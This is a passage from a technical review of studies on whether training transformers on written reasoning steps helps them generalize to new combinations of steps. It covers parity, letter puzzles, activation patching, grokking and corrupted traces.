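If a task is a sequence of $T$ steps and each step offers $D$ choices, there are $D^T$ possible tasks. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, asked how many of these tasks a model must train on before it can do the rest.

Their main experiment uses parity with secret positions, where each task selects $k$ of the $d$ positions in a string of bits. The prompt contains solved examples but does not reveal the positions, and the model has to give the answer for a new string. With traces, each example also includes the running parity of the selected bits. If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the trace for 10110 is 1, 1, 0.

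With two secret positions out of ten, there are 45 tasks. Transformers trained only on answers scored just slightly above chance on unseen tasks, no matter how many of the other tasks they trained on, while those trained with traces became nearly perfect. With seven secret positions out of 15, there are 6,435 tasks, and training with traces on 122 of them was enough for more than 95% accuracy on the unseen ones.

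Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that an idealized learner needs about

$$n = D \ln(100\,DT)$$

randomly chosen training tasks, given enough examples of each. A random task misses a particular choice at a particular step with probability $1 - 1/D$. The probability that all $n$ tasks miss it is at most $e^{-n/D}$. There are $DT$ pairs of a choice and a step, so the probability that any of them is missing is at most $DT e^{-n/D}$, which is 1% for this $n$. If none is missing, the learner has met every part of every possible task. For $D = 15$ and $T = 7$ the formula gives 139 tasks, close to the 122 in the experiment.

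But traces also make it easier to work out the unseen task at test time. The solved examples in the prompt include them, so the model can look for one secret position at a time among 15 candidates. Without traces, it has to identify the right set of seven positions from 6,435 possible sets. This difference could explain the whole benefit of traces, even if no shortcut is involved.

Two further experiments, with three secret positions out of ten, help show what a model must see in training. In the first, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task that included both position 4 and position 6. Accuracy on the removed tasks was 96.2%. In the second, they removed every task with position 5 as the second secret position, and accuracy was 45.6%, which is chance level. The model had learned to use position 5 as the first and third secret position, but not at the point in the trace where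 the second one is used.

The approach also worked on other kinds of tasks. For chains of additions and multiplications on bits, training on a few hundred tasks was enough to generalize to a family of about 33 million. For words translated through a chain of languages, a few hundred were enough to generalize to about a million. But in translation, the number of training tasks needed grew linearly with the length of the chain instead of logarithmically, perhaps because errors accumulate.

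A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on two-step calculations with seven operators, leaving out one of the 49 possible operator pairs. The models had to infer the operators from a worked example and apply them to a new number. They solved some problems with the missing pair, and removing the intermediate steps from the training text roughly halved their accuracy.

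### Letter puzzles in which new combinations fail

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* reports the strongest opposing result. The researchers trained models from scratch on short strings of letters with two operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. When the task is to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the trace gives NCCY with F2 still to apply, and the answer is CCYN.

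Each successive test differed more from the training data. The last column gives the percentage of problems for which both the trace and the answer were correct.

| Change | Trained on | Tested on | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100 |
| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01 |
| One new operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0 |
| Only new operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0 |

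The last two rows are weak evidence about reasoning, because F2 is an arbitrary label and a model trained from scratch without it has no information about what it means. A person could not solve those problems either. The second row is the serious challenge, because the model's training included F2 as both a first and a second operation.

The researchers also scored traces and answers separately.

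| Trained on | Tested on | Trace correct (%) | Answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0 | 100 |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0 | 100 |

In the last two rows, the model applied the operations in the order it had learned. The trace was therefore wrong, but the answer was right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Checking only the answers would have missed the problem. When the researchers instead paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, the order mattered, and both traces and answers scored 0% in the equivalent tests.

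In the first two rows, the model did the first operation correctly and then answered as if the second were one it had seen in that position. The 0.01% of answers that were correct appear to be luck, because the wrong operation can produce the right answer. For example, F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA. This happens for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

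The training data suggest a reason for the error. In the first row, every training problem that begins with F2 continues with F1, so a model can ignore the second label whenever the first is F2 and still fit every trace. Step supervision cannot remove this shortcut because every trace is consistent with it. Atom-Task does not allow this shortcut because several operations can follow each one in its training chains, so the model has to read the list. The researchers did not test this explanation by adding more operations, and their string reversal experiments again used only two operations at a time.

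A little extra training that added about 0.015% of the unseen data was enough for the models to generalize quickly to the new transformations. For the new-combination case, this fits the idea that the models could already perform the operations and had only learned a wrong rule for choosing between them. But the models also had a weakness unrelated to choosing the operation. In another test, they had seen all the letters but not in those arrangements, and the share of fully correct outputs again fell to zero.

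### Replies, and tests on larger models

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that the paper's model, with about 600,000 parameters, is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argues that the puzzles require only calculation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course. He points out that the researchers do not compare models with people, who also do worse on unfamiliar problems.

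The objection about size is weaker against the paper's full set of experiments. Models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch showed the same pattern. Two fine-tuned pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, were perfect on familiar combinations but scored 8.5% and 0.01%, respectively, on a new combination of known operations. The other two objections count against broad claims about whether models "really" reason. They matter less for the question of whether training on steps makes those steps reusable, since Atom-Task is also pure calculation.

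The contrast with Atom-Task is even greater when the number of steps changes. After fine-tuning on problems with exactly two operations, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B solved almost none with one or three. Liang and colleagues' smaller model, trained only on three-step problems, solved 96% of five-step ones.

Pretraining cannot explain this difference, because all three models were pretrained. The amount of fine-tuning might explain it. The letter experiments used 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats, while Liang and colleagues' model trained on 1,666 problems three times. Long training on a narrow set of problems could have fixed the two-step format more firmly in the letter models. The experiments also differ in the number of operations and the layout of the trace, and no one has varied these factors one at a time.

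### How much variety the training combinations need

A simple explanation for these differing results is that step supervision transfers to new combinations when the model has seen every step and its format, but not to new steps. Atom-Task and most of the parity results fit this explanation. The letter puzzles do not, because the model failed on a new combination even though it had seen both operations in the same format.

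Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide another counterexample, with far more operations, in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. They fine-tuned a model on correct traces for combinations of 24 string functions, with various rules for passing results from one step to another. The model solved 91% of the two-step combinations it had trained on but only 30% of new ones. For three-step combinations, the figures were 83% and 22%. The training traces covered all 24 functions, so unfamiliar functions cannot explain the drop.

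Kong and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own traces and receives a reward if the final answer is correct. Accuracy on new combinations rose to 67% for two steps and 55% for three. The reward did not depend on the intermediate steps, so supervising them is not the only way to make them reusable. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model on three-step traces and tested it on new four-step problems. Accuracy was 4.8% after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised it to 14.8% when the model practised single functions and 42.6% when it practised three-step combinations. Practising the functions in combination therefore helped much more than practising them separately.

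Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied variety more directly. They trained small transformers on sequences of functions and controlled how often each function appeared at each position and next to every other function. Both answer-only models and models trained on intermediate results were less accurate when these frequencies differed more between training and test. This agrees with the results of the parity experiment, which had a missing second position, and the letter puzzles, which had a missing pair.

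Pruthi and colleagues also found that some apparent successes of answer-only training come from sequences that look new but have the same overall effect as a training sequence. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking that letter first and then sorting it. When they removed such overlaps between training and test, answer-only accuracy fell to nearly zero. An answer-only model can therefore pass a test of new combinations without having learned the separate operations.

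Transfer therefore requires more than seeing each step during training. The model also has to see the step at the position where the test needs it, and in enough different combinations that it cannot infer the step from neighbouring ones. Pruthi and colleagues' controlled comparisons support this for small transformers trained from scratch. For pretrained models, the support comes mostly from comparing experiments that also differ in their tasks, trace formats and amounts of training.

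## Evidence from inside trained models

Models with the same accuracy can use different procedures, as Gatmiry and colleagues found when they removed a layer from their sorting networks. Researchers can also make much smaller changes inside a trained network and trace how they affect the answer. This gives more direct evidence about the rule the model follows than its accuracy does.

### Activation patching

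A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads, and every layer updates these lists. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, applied it to arithmetic modulo 23, where results wrap around so that they always lie between 0 and 22. One of their problems is:

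```
a = 1 + 4,  d = 5 − a,  c = 1 + d,  c = ?
```

Here a is 5, d is 0 and c is 1. The method takes three runs.

- In the clean run, the network reads this problem, and the researchers record its score for the correct answer, 1.
- In the corrupted run, the network reads the same problem with the first number changed from 1 to 6. Now a is 10, d is 18 (because 5 − 10 = −5, and −5 + 23 = 18) and c is 19. The researchers save the hidden states.
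- In the patched run, the network reads the original problem again, but the researchers overwrite the hidden states at one place with those from the corrupted run.

If the score for 1 falls, the overwritten states carried information that the answer depends on. Lin and colleagues measure the relative fall,

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{patched}}}{s_{\text{clean}}},$$

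where $s$ is the network's raw score for the correct answer before it converts its scores to probabilities. A fall from 20 to 5 is an effect of 0.75. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of the route from the changed number to the answer.

The map shows where information travels. To find out what that information is, the researchers can change the problem while keeping an intermediate result the same. In the problem a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15. Changing the first two equations to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 leaves d at 15, while changing them to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4 makes d 9. If the network computes d and afterwards uses only d, patching the states that follow the second equation should have an effect when d changes and almost none when d stays the same.

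### Stepwise computation without written steps

Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems with one to five steps, using answer-only training. The equations always appeared in the order of calculation. To prevent the model from recalling stored intermediate results, they left out test problems that shared more than their first step with a training problem.

The model solved 100% of new problems with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Patching had large effects at the end of each equation, and these appeared in deeper layers for later equations. The effects faded from the third equation on when the changes to the problem left the second result the same, but remained strong when the changes altered that result. The model had therefore learned to compute each intermediate result and pass it to the next step.

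A further test by Lin and colleagues supports this. When they restricted attention to the latest six tokens, the length of one equation, the model failed completely, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached back into the previous equation. This alone would be weak evidence, because several layers together could pass the original numbers over longer distances, but the patching experiments indicate that the model passes intermediate results instead.

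Answer-only training therefore does not always produce a shortcut. Here it produced much the same calculation that a reasoning trace would have written out, and the calculation worked on problems longer than any in training. However, each step used deeper layers than the one before, so a 12-layer network would presumably run out of layers on long enough problems. The model also had no need to read the variable names, because each variable always came from the previous equation. Lin and colleagues point out that this fixed pattern made the task learnable, and a model that ignores the names would fail if the equations were in a different order.

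### Shuffled equations

They then trained a model on the same kind of problems with the equations in varying orders. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Order in the test | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calculation | 100 | 87 | 57 | 43 | 23 |
| Reverse order | 100 | 81 | 51 | 38 | 19 |
| Random order | 100 | 83 | 53 | 37 | 23 |

The order of the equations in the test made little difference, but subtracting a variable made a large difference. In the problem a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, a model can ignore the variables and add up the numbers with the signs in front of them, which gives the correct answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, then a is 8, b is −5, or 18 modulo 23, and c is 22. The same method then gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, which is incorrect.

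The correct sum is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2, so subtracting the variable *a* reverses the signs of the two numbers in it. In a longer chain, a number's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of later equations subtract a variable. So a model that works by adding up the numbers has to solve a small parity problem for each one.

In the training data, each equation after the first has a 25% chance of subtracting a variable. The next table groups five-step problems by how many of their equations subtract a variable. The first row is calculated from the 25% chance, and the other rows give percent accuracy when the equations are in random order. A problem template is a calculation without specific variable names.

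| | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of five-step problems | 32 | 42 | 21 | 5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Larger, pretrained GPT-2 | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
| Same, 50,000 templates per length | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| Same, 500,000 five-step templates | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100 | 89 | 81 | 74 | 61 |

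On problems with two or more subtracted variables, the model trained from scratch did no better than chance (1 in 23, or 4%). Chaining is not a shortcut in the strict sense, since it gives wrong answers on most five-step training problems. The model had failed to learn the longer problems and used a rule that worked on the easy ones.

The pretrained GPT-2 with the most data is closer to a real case of shortcut learning. Its accuracy is about 98% when weighted by the shares in the first row, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal a problem, but the model solved only 44% of the problems in which every variable is subtracted. Accuracy on these problems rose from 8% to 26% to 44% as the data grew. Lin and colleagues conclude that more data does not fix the underlying flaw. However, these problems make up only 0.4% of five-step problems, or about 100 of the 25,000 templates in the smallest dataset,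 so the results could also mean that the model is slowly learning a rare case.

Patching on the larger pretrained GPT-2 gives some direct evidence of chaining. In three-step problems without a subtracted variable, only the states at the numbers and at the output affected the answer. When the second equation subtracted a variable, the state at that variable also affected the answer. The network apparently added up the numbers when that was enough and otherwise used a different method.

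### A circuit for combining two facts

Lin and colleagues' problems include everything the model needs to solve them. In another kind of compound task, the model has to combine facts it learned separately in training. For example, a model that learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". Michelle, the entity that links the two facts, is called the bridge.

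Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used answer-only training on eight-layer transformers, starting from scratch, with 40,000 invented facts of this kind (20 for each of 2,000 entities). The training data included every fact on its own, but the two-step training questions used only 95% of the facts. The in-distribution test combined those same facts in new ways, and the out-of-distribution test combined the remaining 2,000 facts with each other.

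After about 14,000 updates, the model correctly answered more than 99% of the training questions but at most 9% of the new in-distribution ones. When training continued for about 50 times as long, in-distribution accuracy became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero even after two million updates.

To find out what had changed, Wang, Yue and colleagues combined patching with the logit lens, which uses the network's output layer to convert a hidden state into a ranking of possible tokens. In the trained network, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge by layer 5, and the upper layers use the bridge to look up the second fact. The connection from the bridge to the answer was very weak when the model had just fitted its training data, and it grew much stronger over the long training that followed.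 The model had apparently memorized most of the two-step answers at first.

They explain the change by how much each method has to store. The training set has 7.2 two-step questions for each of the 38,000 facts used in them, so memorizing means storing about 274,000 answers on top of the 40,000 facts. The two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours solutions with less to store, and stronger weight decay made the change happen sooner. Raising the ratio of two-step questions to facts also sped it up, but adding entities at the same ratio did not. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

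The same reasoning explains the failure on the held-out facts. Each layer has its own parameters, so the upper layers can look up a fact only if they store a copy of it. The held-out facts were never the second step of a training question, so training did not push the model to store them there. When the model failed on these facts, it still had the correct bridge at layer 5 but could not complete the second lookup. This is a shortcut in the strict sense, and the model learned it because second copies of the held-out facts would have made the solution larger without improving its fit to the training data.

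The result was different for comparison questions, where the model learned attribute values, such as people's ages, and had to say which of two entities had the larger value. After grokking, it also succeeded on facts it had never seen in a comparison. The lower layers look up both values at the same time, so one copy of each fact is enough. In a harder version, training omitted some entities' values and gave only some of their comparisons with other entities. The model still correctly answered 99.3% of questions comparing two of these entities, and it had inferred most of the missing values internally. Whether answer-only training led to a shortcut therefore depended on whether the lookups could happen in parallel.

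### Similar scores from different circuits

Sharing parameters across all layers should help if separate copies of the facts are the problem. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that it improved out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such networks in more detail, using the same kind of data. Their model fitted its training questions after about 100,000 updates. Over the next 200,000, it began to produce the right bridge for held-out facts, but it needed about a million updates in all to answer reliably.

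They then added two-step training questions that paired held-out facts with ordinary ones. When each held-out fact appeared in both positions, the model learned within 300,000 updates, and the bridge appeared in its middle layers whenever it answered correctly. When the held-out facts appeared only in the second position, accuracy again rose long after the model had fitted its training data, as in grokking, but the model reached its correct answers through a different circuit that did not use the bridge.

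When He and colleagues taught the models 2,000 new facts, models that used the bridge could answer two-step questions in which a new fact came first, but not those in which it came second. Models without the bridge learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. High accuracy on held-out facts therefore did not guarantee that a model had learned a reusable procedure, and even the intended circuit worked for only some questions involving new facts.

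He and colleagues also found that networks used the same route for familiar combinations before and after grokking. They argue that grokking gradually connects more facts to an existing route, while Wang, Yue and colleagues describe a change from memorizing to reasoning. Both accounts could be right, because only He and colleagues' networks shared parameters across layers.

### How written steps change the circuit

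Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-fact experiment with step supervision in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*. Given the first entity and two relations, the model had to write the bridge entity and then the answer. It reached near-perfect in-distribution accuracy in about 4,000 updates and also learned to combine the held-out facts. A two-layer version reached 99.4% accuracy on the held-out combinations.

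When the model writes out the intermediate step, its circuit has two separate stages. The model first finds the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, and writes it. It then reads the bridge as a new input token and looks up the next fact starting from the bottom layer, so the second lookup can use the same copy of the facts as the first.

This is some of the clearest evidence about why written steps help, and it does not support the simplest version of the shortcut explanation. The answer-only model already represented the correct bridge internally, so a trace containing the bridge would not have contradicted its rule. Writing the bridge helps because the model can then use the same layers again, which gives it access to stored facts as well as extra depth. This is closest to the explanation that traces provide more computation.

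A small test by Yao and colleagues suggests the same thing. They took models trained with traces, ran the layers twice and put a placeholder where the bridge would normally appear. They report that the models could still predict the final answer, but they give no accuracy figure. If this holds up, the written token is not essential after training, as long as the information can pass through the same layers again.

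Yao and colleagues also emphasize that, for familiar combinations, the bridge appears at layer 3 with step supervision and at layer 5 without it. They say the earlier appearance leaves more layers for the second step. But in the circuit they describe, the second step starts again from the bottom layer, so it does not need the extra layers. The model also succeeds on held-out facts, even though the bridge for those appears only at layer 5.

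The improvement did not extend to longer chains. A model trained on one and two steps could not answer three-step questions directly, but it could answer them when the researchers split each one into two overlapping two-step questions. When training included three-step examples, accuracy exceeded 90% on both familiar and held-out facts, and the circuit had three stages.

It is also unclear how new the held-out combinations were. Yao and colleagues describe them as pairs of relations that never occur together in training. The 200 relations make 40,000 ordered pairs, and there are about 274,000 two-step training questions. If the facts were split at random, nearly every pair would occur in training. The experiment would then test familiar pairs on facts that are new to those pairs, as Wang, Yue and colleagues do.

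Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which has an error. For $N$ training examples and a constant $R$ that limits how much the loss varies, they bound the gap between test and training loss by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{N}\, D(P_{\text{test}} \,\|\, P_{\text{train}})}.$$

The theorem implies that the gap vanishes as $N$ grows, for any finite divergence. But if a fixed rule is wrong on 10% of training problems and 50% of test problems, more training data cannot close that gap. The proof averages the loss over $N$ examples but uses the divergence for only one example. The divergence for $N$ independent examples is $N$ times as large, which cancels the $N$ in the formula. The version for traces replaces the divergence with an upper bound on it, so it cannot show that traces reduce the gap. The experiments do not depend on the theorem.

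### Wrong steps in the training data

To test how correct the steps need to be, Yao and colleagues replaced some of the entities in the training traces with random ones. They trained a two-layer model for 20,000 updates and tested three kinds of damage. With undamaged traces, the model's accuracy was 100.0% on new combinations of familiar facts and 99.4% on combinations of held-out facts.

| Share of traces damaged | Wrong answer only | Wrong bridge only | Both wrong |
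|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.0 / 97.8 | 53.3 / 51.3 | 55.4 / 53.7 |
| 20% | 95.1 / 77.6 | 10.6 / 7.5 | 11.5 / 8.4 |
| 40% | 86.6 / 49.1 | 1.8 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.3 |

Training traces with a wrong bridge did far more harm than traces with a wrong answer, and traces with both errors did no more harm than those with only a wrong bridge. One case suggests that the damage can spread between questions that share a first entity and relation. The model repeated a wrong bridge from a damaged training trace, although the new question had a different second relation. When the researchers asked for the first fact alone, the model still ranked the correct entity first and the wrong one second, so it had kept the fact but no longer used it reliably in two-step questions.

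Fine-tuning a pretrained model on word problems gave the opposite result. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MetaMathQA solutions for 1,000 updates and tested it on GSM8K. They damaged the solutions by deleting intermediate results or making them wrong, but left the final answers correct. Accuracy was 69.4% with clean solutions and 68.8% at the highest damage setting. Results from other experiments with wrong steps vary just as much.

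A possible reason is that the pretrained model could already do the arithmetic. Yao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B scored only 14.6% before fine-tuning, but this may understate its ability, since such a score can depend on how researchers prompt the model and read its answers. Part of the 68.8% could then come from an existing ability to solve problems in writing, which even damaged traces would bring out. The two-fact model, by contrast, had nothing else to learn from about how to combine its facts.

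### Reading only the tokens a step needs

Saliency estimates how much each input token influences a model's output. *Learning Minimal Contexts* (2026) uses it to argue that language models generalize by finding small sets of tokens that are enough to predict the next one. The experiments used small models trained from scratch on arithmetic and tested on problems entirely outside the training distribution. With step supervision, the models came to rely on stable minimal sets of tokens and generalized well. Giving all problems the same format strengthened the effect, and the models did not need worked examples in the prompt.

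This fits the structure of compound tasks. A model needs only the current bit and the previous parity to write the next parity in a trace, but it needs every bit to give the final parity at once. A longer input or irrelevant cues elsewhere in it would not affect a model that reads only the two relevant tokens.

Saliency is weaker evidence than an intervention because it estimates influence without changing what the model can read. Anil and colleagues intervened by masking tokens in a parity task, and found that models trained on traces do not always learn to ignore irrelevant tokens on their own. Step supervision makes it possible for a model to rely on only a few tokens, but whether it learns to do so also depends on the format and on how easily it can find those tokens.

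### Supervising results that the model does not write

Step supervision normally changes both what the model learns from and how much it computes before answering. *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, from the University of Chicago, reports an experiment that changed only what the model learned from. A two-layer model failed completely at multiplication when trained in the standard way. The researchers then added a second training objective, which required linear functions of the hidden states to predict the running sums that arise during multiplication. With this addition, the model reached 99% accuracy without writing any steps.

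The model had the same number of layers in both cases, so a lack of computation cannot explain the original failure. The running sums gave it a better training signal, as the theories about information and ease of learning predict. But the failure does not look like a shortcut, because the model had not learned the task.

In the two-fact task, by contrast, the network produced the intermediate result, but its upper layers had no copies of the held-out facts they needed to use it. Supervising the intermediate result inside the network would probably not help, because the upper layers would still lack those copies.

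### What large models can do without written steps

Lin and colleagues also tested large pretrained models in use in early 2025, telling them to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. When the problems were rewritten as sentences about apples, with the steps in order, the drop was from 94% to 28% for GPT-4o and from 98% to 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

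This pattern suggests that these models also chained numbers, since a model that worked through the steps should have done worse with nine steps than with three. The evidence is less direct than for the small models because Lin and colleagues did not examine the large models' hidden states or control their training data.

Newer models can do much more than older ones without writing out reasoning steps. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically takes on tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

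The horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Implicit reasoning is therefore improving steadily, and results from GPT-4o are not a reliable guide to current models. But the time a person needs for a task is not the same as the number of dependent steps in it, and the benchmarks cover subjects as different as coding and theory of mind. A longer horizon could come from better stepwise computation, more parallel calculation or more effective shortcuts. Repeating the subtraction test on current models would help to distinguish these explanations.

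When models write out steps, their hidden states give some indication of whether they already had the answer. Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that on compositional tasks, a clear signal of the final answer appears in these states only near the end of the trace. Earlier states sometimes contain a rough indication of the answer, but it is less accurate than the model's answer when it responds without writing steps. On these tasks, at least, the models seem to work out the answer while writing the steps instead of explaining one they already had.

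## Experiments that corrupt or hide the reasoning steps

If training on written steps works by teaching a model how the parts of a problem depend on each other, false steps should remove the benefit. Researchers have tested this with steps from other problems, steps that end in wrong answers, rows of dots, and steps that exist only in the model's hidden states.

Most of these experiments measure whether traces raise accuracy, not whether they remove a particular shortcut. Testing for shortcut removal requires a known wrong rule that fits the training data, test problems on which that rule fails, and models trained both with and without written steps. Two experiments with planted cues (spurious correlations that researchers deliberately add to the training data) meet the first two conditions but don't fully compare models trained with and without written steps.

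### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The model reads the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and must write a legal series of moves from start to goal. The trace records a run of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. It lists each cell the algorithm considers or finishes with, with the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left.

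In the swapped training set, each maze keeps its correct path but is paired with the trace of a different maze. The trace contains no information about the maze it is paired with, so it cannot contradict a wrong rule for solving that maze.

The researchers trained models with 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One training set came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and the other had walls scattered at random. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces written in English. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves and can have many.

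| Training mazes and format | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answer-only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
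| Qwen3-8B, Wilson, answer-only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson, swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The models trained from scratch did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, or better, even on unfamiliar kinds of maze. A second run on the random-wall mazes, with different starting weights, gave the same pattern. The rise from 10% to 83% on Wilson mazes therefore cannot come from learning the true steps for each maze. It also cannot come from removing a shortcut, because the answer-only model had not learned to solve familiar mazes.

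Swapped traces could still help in at least two ways. They often run to thousands of tokens, and the network can do calculations about the current maze at each position, whatever the text there is. They are also valid searches of other mazes, so learning to predict them may teach the model something about mazes in general.

Across the five test sets, the first error was a malformed step in 36% of outputs from the Wilson model trained on correct traces, compared with 10% for the model trained on swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues note that models trained on correct traces also often kept writing until they reached the length limit without giving a valid path. A model that writes a generic trace has no search to keep track of, which probably makes it easier to reach the answer. The swapped models may therefore have scored better partly because the models trained on correct traces often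 failed to finish.

When the researchers swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The need for consistency could also help explain why randomly dropping steps did so much harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the others, but these results support the opposite conclusion about the value of correct steps. The answer-only model was almost perfect on familiar mazes but dropped to 78% on depth-first ones. Correct traces raised that to 99%, while swapped traces left it at 77%. Swapped traces were no better than bare answers on any test except random walls, where both scored below 1%. On drunkard's-walk mazes, however, the answer-only model did best.

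### Swapped and shuffled traces in word problems

Swapped traces failed much more clearly in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which used iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23. A salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16. The answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which reduces to 14.

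The researchers trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. They swapped traces between problems and also shuffled tokens within traces. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
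| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

The average accuracy of 82% with swapped traces is misleading because it is weighted toward short problems. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Its accuracy therefore fell sharply even on problem lengths it was trained on, which looks more like a limit on computation than a shortcut. Matching the number of operations in the swapped trace to the problem made no difference.

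The form of the answer may explain why swapped traces worked for mazes but not for iGSM. A path through a maze is a long series of moves, and the model reads each move back in before writing the next, so writing the answer involves some step-by-step computation. In iGSM the answer is a single number, so any chain of calculations too long for one forward pass has to be done in the trace, and a trace about another problem cannot contain the intermediate results.

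With 10% shuffling, the model did as well as with correct traces, even on the longest problems, although none of the traces it wrote passed an automatic check of their steps. A lightly shuffled trace still contains most of the quantities and values that later steps need. The model apparently needs this information in the text, but the order doesn't have to be one that a person would accept as a valid derivation.

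### Traces that end in wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied a milder kind of corruption in *Shape of Thought*. They had Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each training problem, then sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller pretrained models on the solutions with right answers, the ones with wrong answers, or solutions written by people.

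The experiments covered competition mathematics (MATH), the GSM8K word problems, short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For MBPP, "wrong" means a program runs but fails at least one test. The table gives each model's best accuracy during training, in percent. The paraphrased solutions are human solutions reworded by Gemma-2-27B-IT.

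| Benchmark and model | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model-written, wrong | Model-written, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
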